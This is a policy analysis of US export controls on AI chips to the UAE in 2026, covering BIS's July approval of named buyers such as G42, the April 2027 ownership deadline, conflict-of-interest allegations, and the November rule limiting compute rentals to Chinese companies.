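Critics of the bargains could point to the AWS sites, which permanently lost some customers' data. Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, rejects the obvious remedy of moving AI work out of the Gulf. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official for the region, called the war an "economic earthquake" for countries that had long marketed themselves as safe havens. Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry* notes that the strikes also exposed weaknesses in the American plan to draw the region away from Chinese AI. A ministry that lost its data in an American cloud outage might well want a second supplier.

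Soliman disagreed with the critics, arguing in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026) that Iran had meant its strikes to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans, and that they had failed. The continued construction supports him, but less than it seems to, because G42 and the Emirati state had already spent heavily on the first phase and had strong reason to finish it. A better test will be whether American companies sign leases for the other 4 GW.

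There is stronger evidence that the war brought the US and UAE governments closer. UAE officials approached the White House about chips after the fighting began, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which relays The Wall Street Journal. They had in mind the example of India, which gained trade benefits after becoming a major American defence partner in 2016. On 10 July, three days after the alleged ship attacks that ended the truce, BIS eased the export rules for the UAE, citing the country's support in the war. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) linked the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran.

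Closer relations with Washington do not make the campus safer from Iran and may put it at greater risk. The IRGC justified its strikes on Amazon by citing the company's support for the American military, so tying the campus more closely to American security gives Iran more to gain by threatening it. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said of the July decision that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran, but that this did not necessarily show it could keep a data centre secure.

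The UAE's terms improved because Washington was now also rewarding it for military help. On commercial grounds alone, the war should have worsened the terms, because it made Gulf sites riskier while American ones stayed out of range. Washington does not appear to have promised to defend the campus in return for that help, although any defence of Al Dhafra Air Base would presumably cover some of the surrounding area.

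The war also changed what each government can threaten to withhold. The UAE's main missile defences, Patriot and THAAD, are American, so Washington could still withhold interceptors and spare parts long after the UAE's chips have arrived. But American forces need the Al Dhafra air base, so a US official who discovered a breach at G42 would have to weigh any penalty against the risk of losing Emirati help in the next round of fighting.

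## Licence-free chips for named buyers in the UAE, July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS allowed a short list of buyers in the UAE to import AI chips without licences. It moved the UAE into a group of close allies, kept the licence requirement for AI chips there, and exempted the listed buyers. Eastland and King report in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that BIS set no cap on the number of chips. Before then, G42's only known allowance was for 35,000 GB300s, with conditions.

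### A better country group, with an exception for chips

BIS first removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which reflect concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, respectively. Membership had restricted some fairly ordinary business. For example, BIS explained in the Federal Register that a company could not use the usual licence exception to show a missile-controlled drone at an Emirati defence trade show. The removal also ended some restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programmes.

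BIS then added the UAE to A:5. Abu Dhabi had lobbied for the change for years, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Freifeld reports that the UAE is the only A:5 member that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments agree on what to control. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in A:5.

Countries in A:5 can normally use a licence exception, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers some military items, commercial satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power. STA has its own certification, notification and record-keeping conditions. BIS limited STA in the UAE to buyers it had approved.

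The move to A:5 would also have ended the general licence requirement for AI chips, because BIS does not enforce that requirement for A:5 countries. But BIS said it would keep enforcing it for the UAE. The law firm Covington points out that, for the most powerful chips, BIS was relying on the worldwide licence requirement in the Diffusion Rule. The administration had promised 14 months earlier to rescind that rule. For less powerful controlled chips, BIS amended the regulations to name the UAE.

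A shipment avoids the licence requirement only if BIS has approved both the ultimate consignee and all end users.

### The approved buyers

| Party in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
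| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review its applications favourably | No | None |
| All others | No, but they may apply for approval | No, but they may apply | None |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors and grantees. The Ministry of Defence can therefore import accelerators without a licence, while the state-owned telecoms company e& cannot. Approving the armed forces also means BIS accepts some military use of these chips. The Emirati security services presumably count as government agencies too, and BIS published no condition on using the chips for surveillance.

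BIS covered every subsidiary of the eight American companies, but it was more specific about G42 and did not list Khazna, the data-centre builder G42 controls.

If MGX paid for 20,000 accelerators, a freight company flew them to Abu Dhabi, and Core42 installed and ran them in a Khazna building, nobody would need a licence under the wording of the rule. Core42 would be both the ultimate consignee and the end user, and BIS does not require the purchaser or the freight company to be on the list. Khazna probably would not count as an end user if it only supplied the building, power and cooling.

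If Core42 later transfers 2,000 of those chips to e&, it needs a licence, because this is an in-country transfer to an unapproved company. If it keeps the chips and rents e& time on them, it probably doesn't need one, because e& never receives the chips. A foreign customer could rent them the same way. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) lists such rentals by Chinese clients among the main fears about the decision.

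### The April 2027 deadline

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to reapply to keep their status.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS did not define what becoming a US company means. It could mean registering in an American state, moving the headquarters or selling most of the shares to Americans. BIS also put this condition only in its explanation of the rule, while the regulation gives just the expiry date and the possibility of further notice. G42 might therefore still need a notice from BIS after becoming a US company, and BIS could presumably extend the approval even if G42 had not become one.

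The deadline limits new deliveries. BIS did not say that G42 would have to return chips it already had, so the company has a good reason to import as many as it can before April, though it may not have room for many. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold about 59,000 to 68,000 GB300s if the 200 MW includes cooling.

G42 has considered several ways to become an American company. In mid-July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 might sell some shares to American investors. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Emirati officials had reportedly promised that Americans would own most of the company.

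Bloomberg reported on 4 September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The report, relayed in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, also mentions setting up a new entity in the United States instead. G42 had made no final decision and told Bloomberg that it did not comment on confidential discussions. Neither G42 nor a buyer appears to have announced a deal by early December. The deadline is in April, and four months is a short time to sell most of a large company chaired by a national security adviser, so a new American entity or an extension from BIS looks more likely.

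### What American ownership would change

G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. The effect of adding more would depend on the powers they received.

G42 could create a parent company in Delaware in which its present owners would hold the same shares. Sheikh Tahnoon could remain chairman, and the same staff in Abu Dhabi would hold the passwords and choose the customers. The parent company would be within easy reach of American courts, but BIS would have no more everyday control over the chips.

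American investment funds that bought 51% would have more influence if their shares carried votes. They could replace an executive who ignored export rules, and they would risk losing money if BIS punished the company. But they would also want G42 to rent out as much computing power as possible, and most funds have little experience checking who is behind a cloud account.

The operator would change in practice if a hyperscaler bought control and put its own managers in charge of the network and customer checks. G42's own chips would then be under much the same control as Microsoft's in Abu Dhabi. That would be a major concession by the UAE, because G42 is its national AI company and is meant to give the country its own computing power.

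A new owner would not necessarily change who uses the chips, because some of G42's computing power is intended for American customers. G42 (2025) describes Stargate UAE as a cluster it is building for OpenAI, and Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* expected American customers to use and sell the computing power from a G42 facility. The chips in G42's own cloud, however, serve Emirati and foreign customers, who are part of what a buyer would be paying for.

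American ownership could make G42 harder to supervise. TNW argues that American ownership is the only arrangement G42 would not have to keep renewing. BIS set no end date for the eight American companies, and if it treated an American-owned G42 the same way, it would lose a regular chance to review the company's conduct. BIS could still remove G42 from the list, but by then American shareholders would have a financial reason to lobby against removal.

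### How BIS adds new buyers

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the applicant within another five days. BIS says it will consider national security, foreign policy, and the applicant's compliance record and capabilities. It has not published a minimum standard that would guarantee approval.

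The Defense and Energy Departments have no stated role, although both had seats on the committee that reviewed data centres under the 2024 Validated End User programme. The Commerce Secretary can still ask for the Pentagon's opinion but does not have to.

This could matter a lot for companies like G42. Some Pentagon officials had doubted that G42 had really broken with China, and Middle East Eye reported in 2025 that US officials did not want to sell it advanced chips directly. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system would leave no room for debate within the administration. Buyers will welcome that after the delays of 2025, but it also makes it easier for officials to approve a company before properly examining objections.

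BIS expects to receive about 50 fewer licence applications a year, which it calculates will save 25 hours of paperwork and $950. But without those applications, officials lose the chance to ask about customers and attach conditions.

BIS did not put MGX on the list, but said that it "intends to favorably review" semiconductor and server licence applications involving the fund. Morgan Lewis stresses that these transactions still need individual review. BIS did not explain why it singled out an investment company. MGX might want to own servers and lease them to an operator, which would separate ownership of the chips from control over their use.

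The rule may also reduce American scrutiny of some Emirati investments. A foreign investor in a US company with critical technology may have to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews such deals for security risks. Morgan Lewis says STA eligibility can remove this requirement in some cases. For now, only the Emirati government seems likely to benefit, because G42 and Core42 cannot use STA.

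### Which security duties are public

The BIS rule adds no new security duties for AI chips. It does not require approved buyers to screen cloud customers, report how they use the chips or let American inspectors into their data centres. It also does not specifically require them to protect model weights from theft.

Older restrictions still apply, including the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China. Exporters may also need a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the chips to train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction on behalf of a company from China or another D:5 country. An approved buyer may not deal in chips that it knows are involved in an export violation.

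These restrictions do not cover most commercial uses. If a Chinese retailer rented Core42's chips to train a shopping assistant, the restriction on military intelligence would not apply unless Core42 had reason to suspect another purpose. BIS added limits on Chinese cloud customers in November 2026.

Any broader security duties for G42 come from arrangements that outsiders cannot read in full. When Commerce approved chips for G42 in November 2025, it required security and reporting measures but did not publish them. Inc. Arabia reported that G42's Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines, would govern how the company used those chips. It is unclear whether G42 must also use this system for chips it now buys without a licence.

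Just Security argues that the limits on remote access from China have disappeared, because BIS had imposed them through licences that G42 no longer needs. Under the published rules, that seems correct for new chips, at least until November. The old conditions presumably still cover chips that arrived under the 2025 approval, so reporting duties could apply to only one of two identical racks in the same Abu Dhabi hall.

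G42 will probably run both racks the same way, at least until April, because separate systems would be inconvenient and it wants BIS to renew its approval. But if G42 dropped a security measure it had only promised to take, BIS might have no export violation to punish. BIS could refuse to renew the approval, but that would affect future chips, not those already delivered.

In February 2026, Jacob Helberg described to Congress a proposed safeguard called the "common operating picture", a system for tracking work on G42's clusters. It was unfinished in April, when a State Department statement described G42 and its American partners as still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also promised continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance". Three months later, BIS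 removed the licence requirement for G42 without making the system a public condition.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) reports that the UAE reaffirmed its commitment to match its AI investments in the United States. It also mentions the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion but announces no new security measures.

### The case for the rule and the objections

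BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help in the war against Iran and its status as a Major Defense Partner, which the United States had granted in September 2024. It also cited trade and Emirati investment in the United States, which it described as more than $1 trillion in foreign direct investment. The White House's figure for 2023 was only $35 billion, so BIS was probably also counting other holdings or promised investments.

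The reason most relevant to chips was the UAE's own export control system. BIS called the country a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and said that an American export control officer there worked closely with local authorities. This is an advantage over a host with no such controls. But BIS published no figures on how many suspicious shipments the UAE had stopped, and a customs officer who is good at finding smuggled chips may not know who is renting chips.

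Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, argued that the decision would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His view is reasonable if easier access keeps the UAE using American equipment and cloud services, which American companies can inspect and update. That benefit depends on the security measures staying in place.

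Andrew Feldman, head of the American chip company Cerebras, praised the UAE as an exceptional ally and said the policy would keep friendly countries in the American technology ecosystem. G42 is an investor in Cerebras and wants to buy its chips, so he had a commercial interest in the decision.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls under Biden, said the UAE would become a "backdoor for China". He also expected the sales to worsen the chip shortage in the United States and slow data centre construction there.

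The shortage argument is weaker for American companies that lack electricity rather than chips. Where chips are the main constraint, chips sold to G42 are a clearer loss to American companies than chips Microsoft moves to its own data centre in the UAE.

The rule may not send as many chips to the UAE as McGuire feared. Just Security estimates that connecting a 100 MW data centre in the UAE took about 22 months before the war, only two months less than in the United States. It assumes that the war delays construction by six months, raises costs other than computing equipment by 10%, and adds insurance costing 0.5% of the capital cost each year. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE earns a lower return than an American one.

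Under those assumptions and at Epoch AI's prices, a gigawatt of capacity would cost about $1.2 billion more to build and $190 million a year more to insure. The delay would be worse for a company with customers waiting. But the Emirati government might pay the extra costs because it wants its own AI industry, so a commercial calculation is a poor guide to how many chips G42 will buy.

### New reports on G42 and China

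The China objection rests partly on what G42 did before its break with Chinese suppliers. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had supplied Huawei with technology that helped improve two Chinese air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17 (relayed in Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*). The technology reportedly included software to optimise the missiles' flight, and American officials thought it would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters.

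The sources did not know whether G42 was aware that China's military would use the technology, and the transfer may have been legal. According to Il Foglio, G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". Even if it is true, it concerns events before G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers, so it is not evidence that American accelerators later reached China. It does show a risk that counting accelerators cannot catch, since G42 could give software to Huawei without moving any chips.

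A July 2026 Wall Street Journal account, relayed by the Jerusalem Post, was more favourable to G42. It describes Jonny Gannon, a veteran CIA officer sent to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether the company could be trusted with American technology. Gannon examined G42's leaders, suppliers and security, and Emirati officials also learned through him what Washington wanted them to change.

Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American* gives more of the Journal's account. Sheikh Tahnoon agreed in June 2023 to American demands that included an independent audit of G42. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, later told Gannon that Americans could visit the data centres and speak to employees. When American intelligence found something that contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon informally told him or the Emirati authorities, and the problem soon disappeared.

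This is better evidence than G42's own assurances, because Gannon could compare what the company told him with intelligence from other sources. It suggests G42 responded to pressure when it badly wanted American chips. But it means some of Xiao's promises were wrong when he made them. Some American officials still distrusted the Emiratis, and Gannon later became a private consultant to American businesspeople in the UAE.

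The account also puts the Huawei equipment that G42 removed at $150 million, much less than the $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, that G42 had told CSIS it scrapped. Both figures could be right if most of the equipment came from other Chinese suppliers, or if one figure is the original price and the other is the depreciated value. Without an inventory, it is hard to tell how much G42 gave up.

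### World Liberty Financial and MGX

Critics also accuse the Trump administration of a conflict of interest, because Sheikh Tahnoon invested in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company partly owned by the president's family. Trump and his sons launched it in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million.

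Documents seen by The Wall Street Journal show that $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family companies and $31 million to entities associated with two other founders, according to a copy of the Journal's report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security For Sale* says the Witkoff family reportedly received at least another $31 million, which would bring the total to at least $249 million. The Journal had not established who received the second $250 million, which was due by July 2025.

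MGX gave World Liberty more business that May when it used the company's stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency, and its issuer can earn interest on the money backing it. The Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that $2 billion of USD1 could earn $80 million a year at 4% interest, of which about $30 million would go to the Trump family.

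Xiao and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel, also joined World Liberty's board, and another G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42. Xiao was therefore helping oversee a Trump family company while the AI company he ran was seeking approvals from Trump's government.

In their June 2026 report, the Senate Democrats list ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after the investment, including the November 2025 chip approval, an arms sale and CFIUS approval of G42's investment in Cerebras. The Democrats write that these decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. After the July rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision "corrupt" and demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler explain it to the Senate Banking Committee.

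Helberg had rejected the charge at the February hearing. He said it wrongly assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it couldn't have had otherwise, because the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its ties with China. Commerce did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment on the July rule. TNW notes that no one has made a finding of improper conduct against any of the parties.

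The order of events does not prove that the US granted access to the chips in return for the investment. Some of the ten actions also helped many other countries, most obviously the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule. Saudi Arabia's Humain received approval for the same number of chips as G42 on the same day, which supports Helberg's point that the administration was eager to sell. The war is also a plausible reason for the timing of the July decision.

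Helberg's argument is less convincing for the terms that only the UAE received. BIS did not give Saudi Arabia A:5 status, and it promised MGX favourable treatment by name without explaining why. This does not establish a motive, because the UAE had offered more security cooperation and matching investment than Saudi Arabia. But an official has a conflict of interest when their family receives money from someone seeking government decisions, whether or not the money affects those decisions.

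The dispute could affect how long the approvals last. Just Security argues that the decision may be vulnerable if relations in the region shift or leadership in Washington changes. BIS made the July changes without public comment, and a later administration could probably reverse them just as quickly. The American companies' approvals have no end date, but after a reversal the companies would need licences for new chips in the UAE.

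## Limits on renting compute to Chinese companies, November 2026

In July 2026, BIS let G42 and Core42 import chips without a licence but published no general limit on how much computing power they could rent to Chinese companies. Four months later, it set a limit for all data centres outside the United States. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to ship AI chips to any such data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s.

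### Why renting was legal

Export law governs where goods go and who receives them, and a company that rents a chip over a network does not receive the chip. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to US export rules, and it repeated this view in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore serve customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence.

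Chinese companies used this gap soon after BIS restricted AI chips in 2022. The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek rented Nvidia A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. By 2026, large data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Parekh argues that the US government mostly chose this system. That argument seems fair, since BIS had twice stated in writing that it did not regulate such rentals.

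The bargains with the UAE only partly closed the gap. Microsoft's 2024 licence reportedly banned training models for people from D:5 countries, and G42 had promised to check its customers. But licence conditions bind only buyers that need a licence. Malaysian buyers did not need one before November 2026, and G42 stopped needing one in July.

### The guidance of May 2026

On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters still needed a licence to send AI chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Some had doubted this because the Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the same part of the regulations as the worldwide licence requirement, which BIS was not enforcing.

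But the guidance did not apply if a Malaysian company bought GB300s and rented them to a Chinese company's local subsidiary, because the chips' recipient was Malaysian. Crowell & Moring also note that genuine data centre operators that followed the export rules could keep using and servicing chips they already had, at least until BIS gave further notice.

### What now needs a licence

In its November rule, BIS limits compute rentals by requiring licences for the chips. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced computing items needs a licence if they know the items will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS may have chosen this route because its power over renting is disputed. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export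 Controls Compliance Programs* describes a perceived gap in its authority, which a bill passed by the House in January 2026 would fill.

The requirement appears to cover all new chips for the data centre, including those that no Chinese company will use. Suppose an operator rents 1,000 H100s to a company from Shenzhen, then orders 50,000 more chips for other customers in the same data centre. If the supplier knows about the Shenzhen contract, it would need a licence for all 50,000. One modest Chinese contract could therefore jeopardise an operator's expansion.

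The rule also applies to chips already delivered. US export rules treat a change of end use as an in-country transfer, even if the chip doesn't move. If a data centre opens with only Emirati customers and signs a large Chinese one two years later, BIS requires whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, to get a licence at that point. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, because BIS does not apply its usual exemption for small amounts of American content.

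BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Three sites that each supply 300 H100s to Chinese companies provide about 4.7 million TPP each, well under the limit. If the sites are linked, their total is 14.2 million and their operator needs a licence. The rule could matter in the UAE if the country spreads its planned campus across several sites and runs them as one cloud.

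Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews all these applications case by case, so it has not ruled out large Chinese contracts. Morrison Foerster says that BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese users are contestable. Operators will probably cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

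### How small the threshold is

At the H100's TPP of 15,832, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

These chips need about 1.5 MW of site power at 2 kW each, or 0.03% of a 5 GW campus. The limit falls to about 303 chips if they are GB300s. Nvidia puts 72 GB300s in a rack, so the limit allows four full racks. The Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary buyer in a capped country import more than twice this much computing power every year without a licence.

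The limit is low enough to prevent frontier training at any single site. At 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights. A Chinese developer could try to rent just under the limit from many separate operators, but would need 66 to reach 50,000 H100s. To train one model, it would have to connect the sites, which might then count as linked.

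Serving a finished model is easier to split across sites than training one, because each site can answer its own users without exchanging much data with the others. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm's view that Chinese developers may move training to China and keep running models overseas.

### What an operator or inspector would have to see

An outsider could not detect a breach of this size from the campus's power use. On a 5 GW campus, the usual margin of error in Epoch AI's power estimates is roughly a thousand times the threshold. An inspector looking at the machines would do little better, because a rack serving a Chinese company looks the same as any other.

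The operator has much better information because its billing and scheduling records show how many chips each account can use. At Epoch AI's prices, 303 GB300s and their share of the building cost about $24 million, so a customer near the threshold would use a tiny part of the campus but still be important to the sales staff.

It is hard to find out who is actually using rented chips. If Core42 rented 1,000 H100s to a Dubai reseller, which passed 800 of them to a Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen, Core42's own records would show only the Dubai customer. A Chinese company could also open ten accounts under different names and rent 80 H100s through each. BIS rules cover indirect access and require data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. But a licence is required only if someone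 has "knowledge" of the Chinese use. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an operator cannot protect itself by refusing to look. It might still have a defence if it asked sensible questions and the reseller lied.

To find such a breach, an inspector would need to know the ultimate owner of every customer and the most chips each could use at once, get the same records from every reseller, and check which other sites share the network. Monthly averages would not be enough, because TPP measures how fast the chips are, not how long someone uses them. On a plain reading, a Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s for a weekend is over the limit, but one that does far more computing by renting 700 all year is not.

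BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, reasoning that they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption spares a lot of ordinary business but makes compliance harder to check. ByteDance, for example, needs recommender systems for TikTok and also develops large language models, so it could use the same rented chips to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore needs to know both who its customer is and what the customer is running, but many cloud customers do not let the operator see their code or data.

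### Five more countries and a warning to the rest

Under the second part of the rule, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced computing items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it says have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they send BIS the required reports, which Stan (2026) describes as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American hyperscaler can therefore keep expanding in Johor without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. Some local operators may look for an American parent, as G42 has done. BIS gave them a clearer test, based on headquarters,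 than it gave G42 in July.

Brazil is the country on the list most like the Gulf hosts. Scala had been pitching a 5 GW campus there, and any company without an American parent would now need a licence to buy chips for it. Brazil's government may therefore have to negotiate terms, as the UAE's did.

BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a downgrade in export status, and that the companies involved could be blacklisted. The threat of a downgrade should worry the UAE more than Malaysia, because the UAE has only just been added to Country Group A:5. But BIS would have to decide what counts as tolerating evasion, and an Emirati government that failed to notice Chinese use of a few racks would not necessarily be tolerating it.

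### Approved buyers in the UAE

BIS applies the rental limit to data centres "wherever located", and its summary of the rule makes no exception for the UAE or for the buyers it approved there in July. Those approvals removed a licence requirement based on the chips' destination, but the rental limit is based on their use, and use-based export rules normally apply in addition to destination-based ones. So Core42 can import GB300s without a licence for its Emirati customers, but it or its supplier would need a licence if the data centre also gave Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP. The same appears to be true of Microsoft and Oracle in Abu Dhabi, because the exemption for American companies applies to the licence requirement for the five new countries, not to the rental limit.

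In the example used for the July rule, a Chinese retailer wanted Core42's chips for a shopping assistant. Core42 could still serve that retailer without a licence, but now only below about 760 H100s. Above that, it would have to apply for a licence or show that the assistant was a commercial recommender system. An assistant that only suggests products might qualify, but one built on a general-purpose language model probably would not.

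The November limits fix much of the weakness in the July rule. G42's customer checks no longer depend only on promises and unpublished conditions, because a large unlicensed contract with a Chinese company would now be an export violation. The deadline for existing services falls seven weeks before G42's and Core42's approvals expire on 6 April 2027, so BIS could compare any licence applications with what the companies had previously told it. The November rule still does not give American officials regular reports on who rents chips in Abu Dhabi.

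The repeal of the worldwide licence requirement makes it unclear whether other Emirati buyers still need a licence. In July, BIS relied on that requirement to keep controlling the most powerful chips in the UAE. BIS has now removed the requirement and, according to Morrison Foerster, restored the older ones for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries. The UAE is no longer in D:4, and BIS does not name it with the five countries added in November. BIS is very unlikely to have meant to exempt every Emirati buyer, because that would make its list of approved companies pointless, so buyers not on the list would be wise to assume that they still need a licence.

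### How companies and experts reacted

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS must now judge applications and enforce the limit, but it may have had little say in the limit's design. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites in their comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027.

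Nvidia had already told its data-centre customers in early November to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). That limit was far looser than BIS's. A 100 MW data centre that earned 49% of its revenue from Chinese companies might be giving them more than thirty times the computing power that BIS now allows without a licence.

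The rule affected business in Southeast Asia within weeks. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), relays a report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Data centres with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that business may return once BIS starts granting licences.

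Nanos and colleagues also estimate that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, at least twelve times the power needed by the 35,000 chips approved for G42 in 2025. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The trade figures include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but Nanos and colleagues argue that average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 for machines from Malaysia and Indonesia suggest AI servers.

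These statistics support the licence requirement for the five countries better than they support the rental limit, because they concern chips that physically reached China. They also don't cover the UAE. If smugglers can move chips on this scale, strict rental limits abroad may make smuggling more attractive to Chinese companies that can no longer rent what they need.

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Supporters of stricter chip controls in Congress added to the political pressure on BIS, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the rule, which lawyers had long been expecting.

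Gulf governments had worried that the scandal would slow Washington's chip approvals. Mohammed Soliman thought the existing deals were safe because they rested on agreements between governments (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance and to how customers use the chips. Both spoke before Huang returned. The new rule gives Nvidia a reason to pay closer attention whoever runs the company, since it needs to know about an operator's Chinese customers before shipping the operator chips.

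### Chip sales to China

The rental limit is in tension with a decision the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made ten months earlier. In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to buyers in China case by case instead of presuming denial. The H200 does as much arithmetic as the H100 and has more memory. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that sales not delay orders from American customers and that an American laboratory test the chips before export. The buyer must screen remote users, and the applicant must list any remote users in China and several other countries.

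BIS also capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to US customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to China, 660 times the rental threshold.

| How a Chinese company gets computing power | BIS's policy since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| It buys H200s for a site in China | Licence needed, case-by-case review on set conditions |
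| It buys GB300s for a site in China | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| It buys either chip for its own site in Malaysia or the UAE | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| A data centre abroad rents it more than 12,000,000 TPP | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| A data centre abroad rents it less | No licence needed under the rental limit |
| It uses chips in a data centre in the United States | No general licence requirement |

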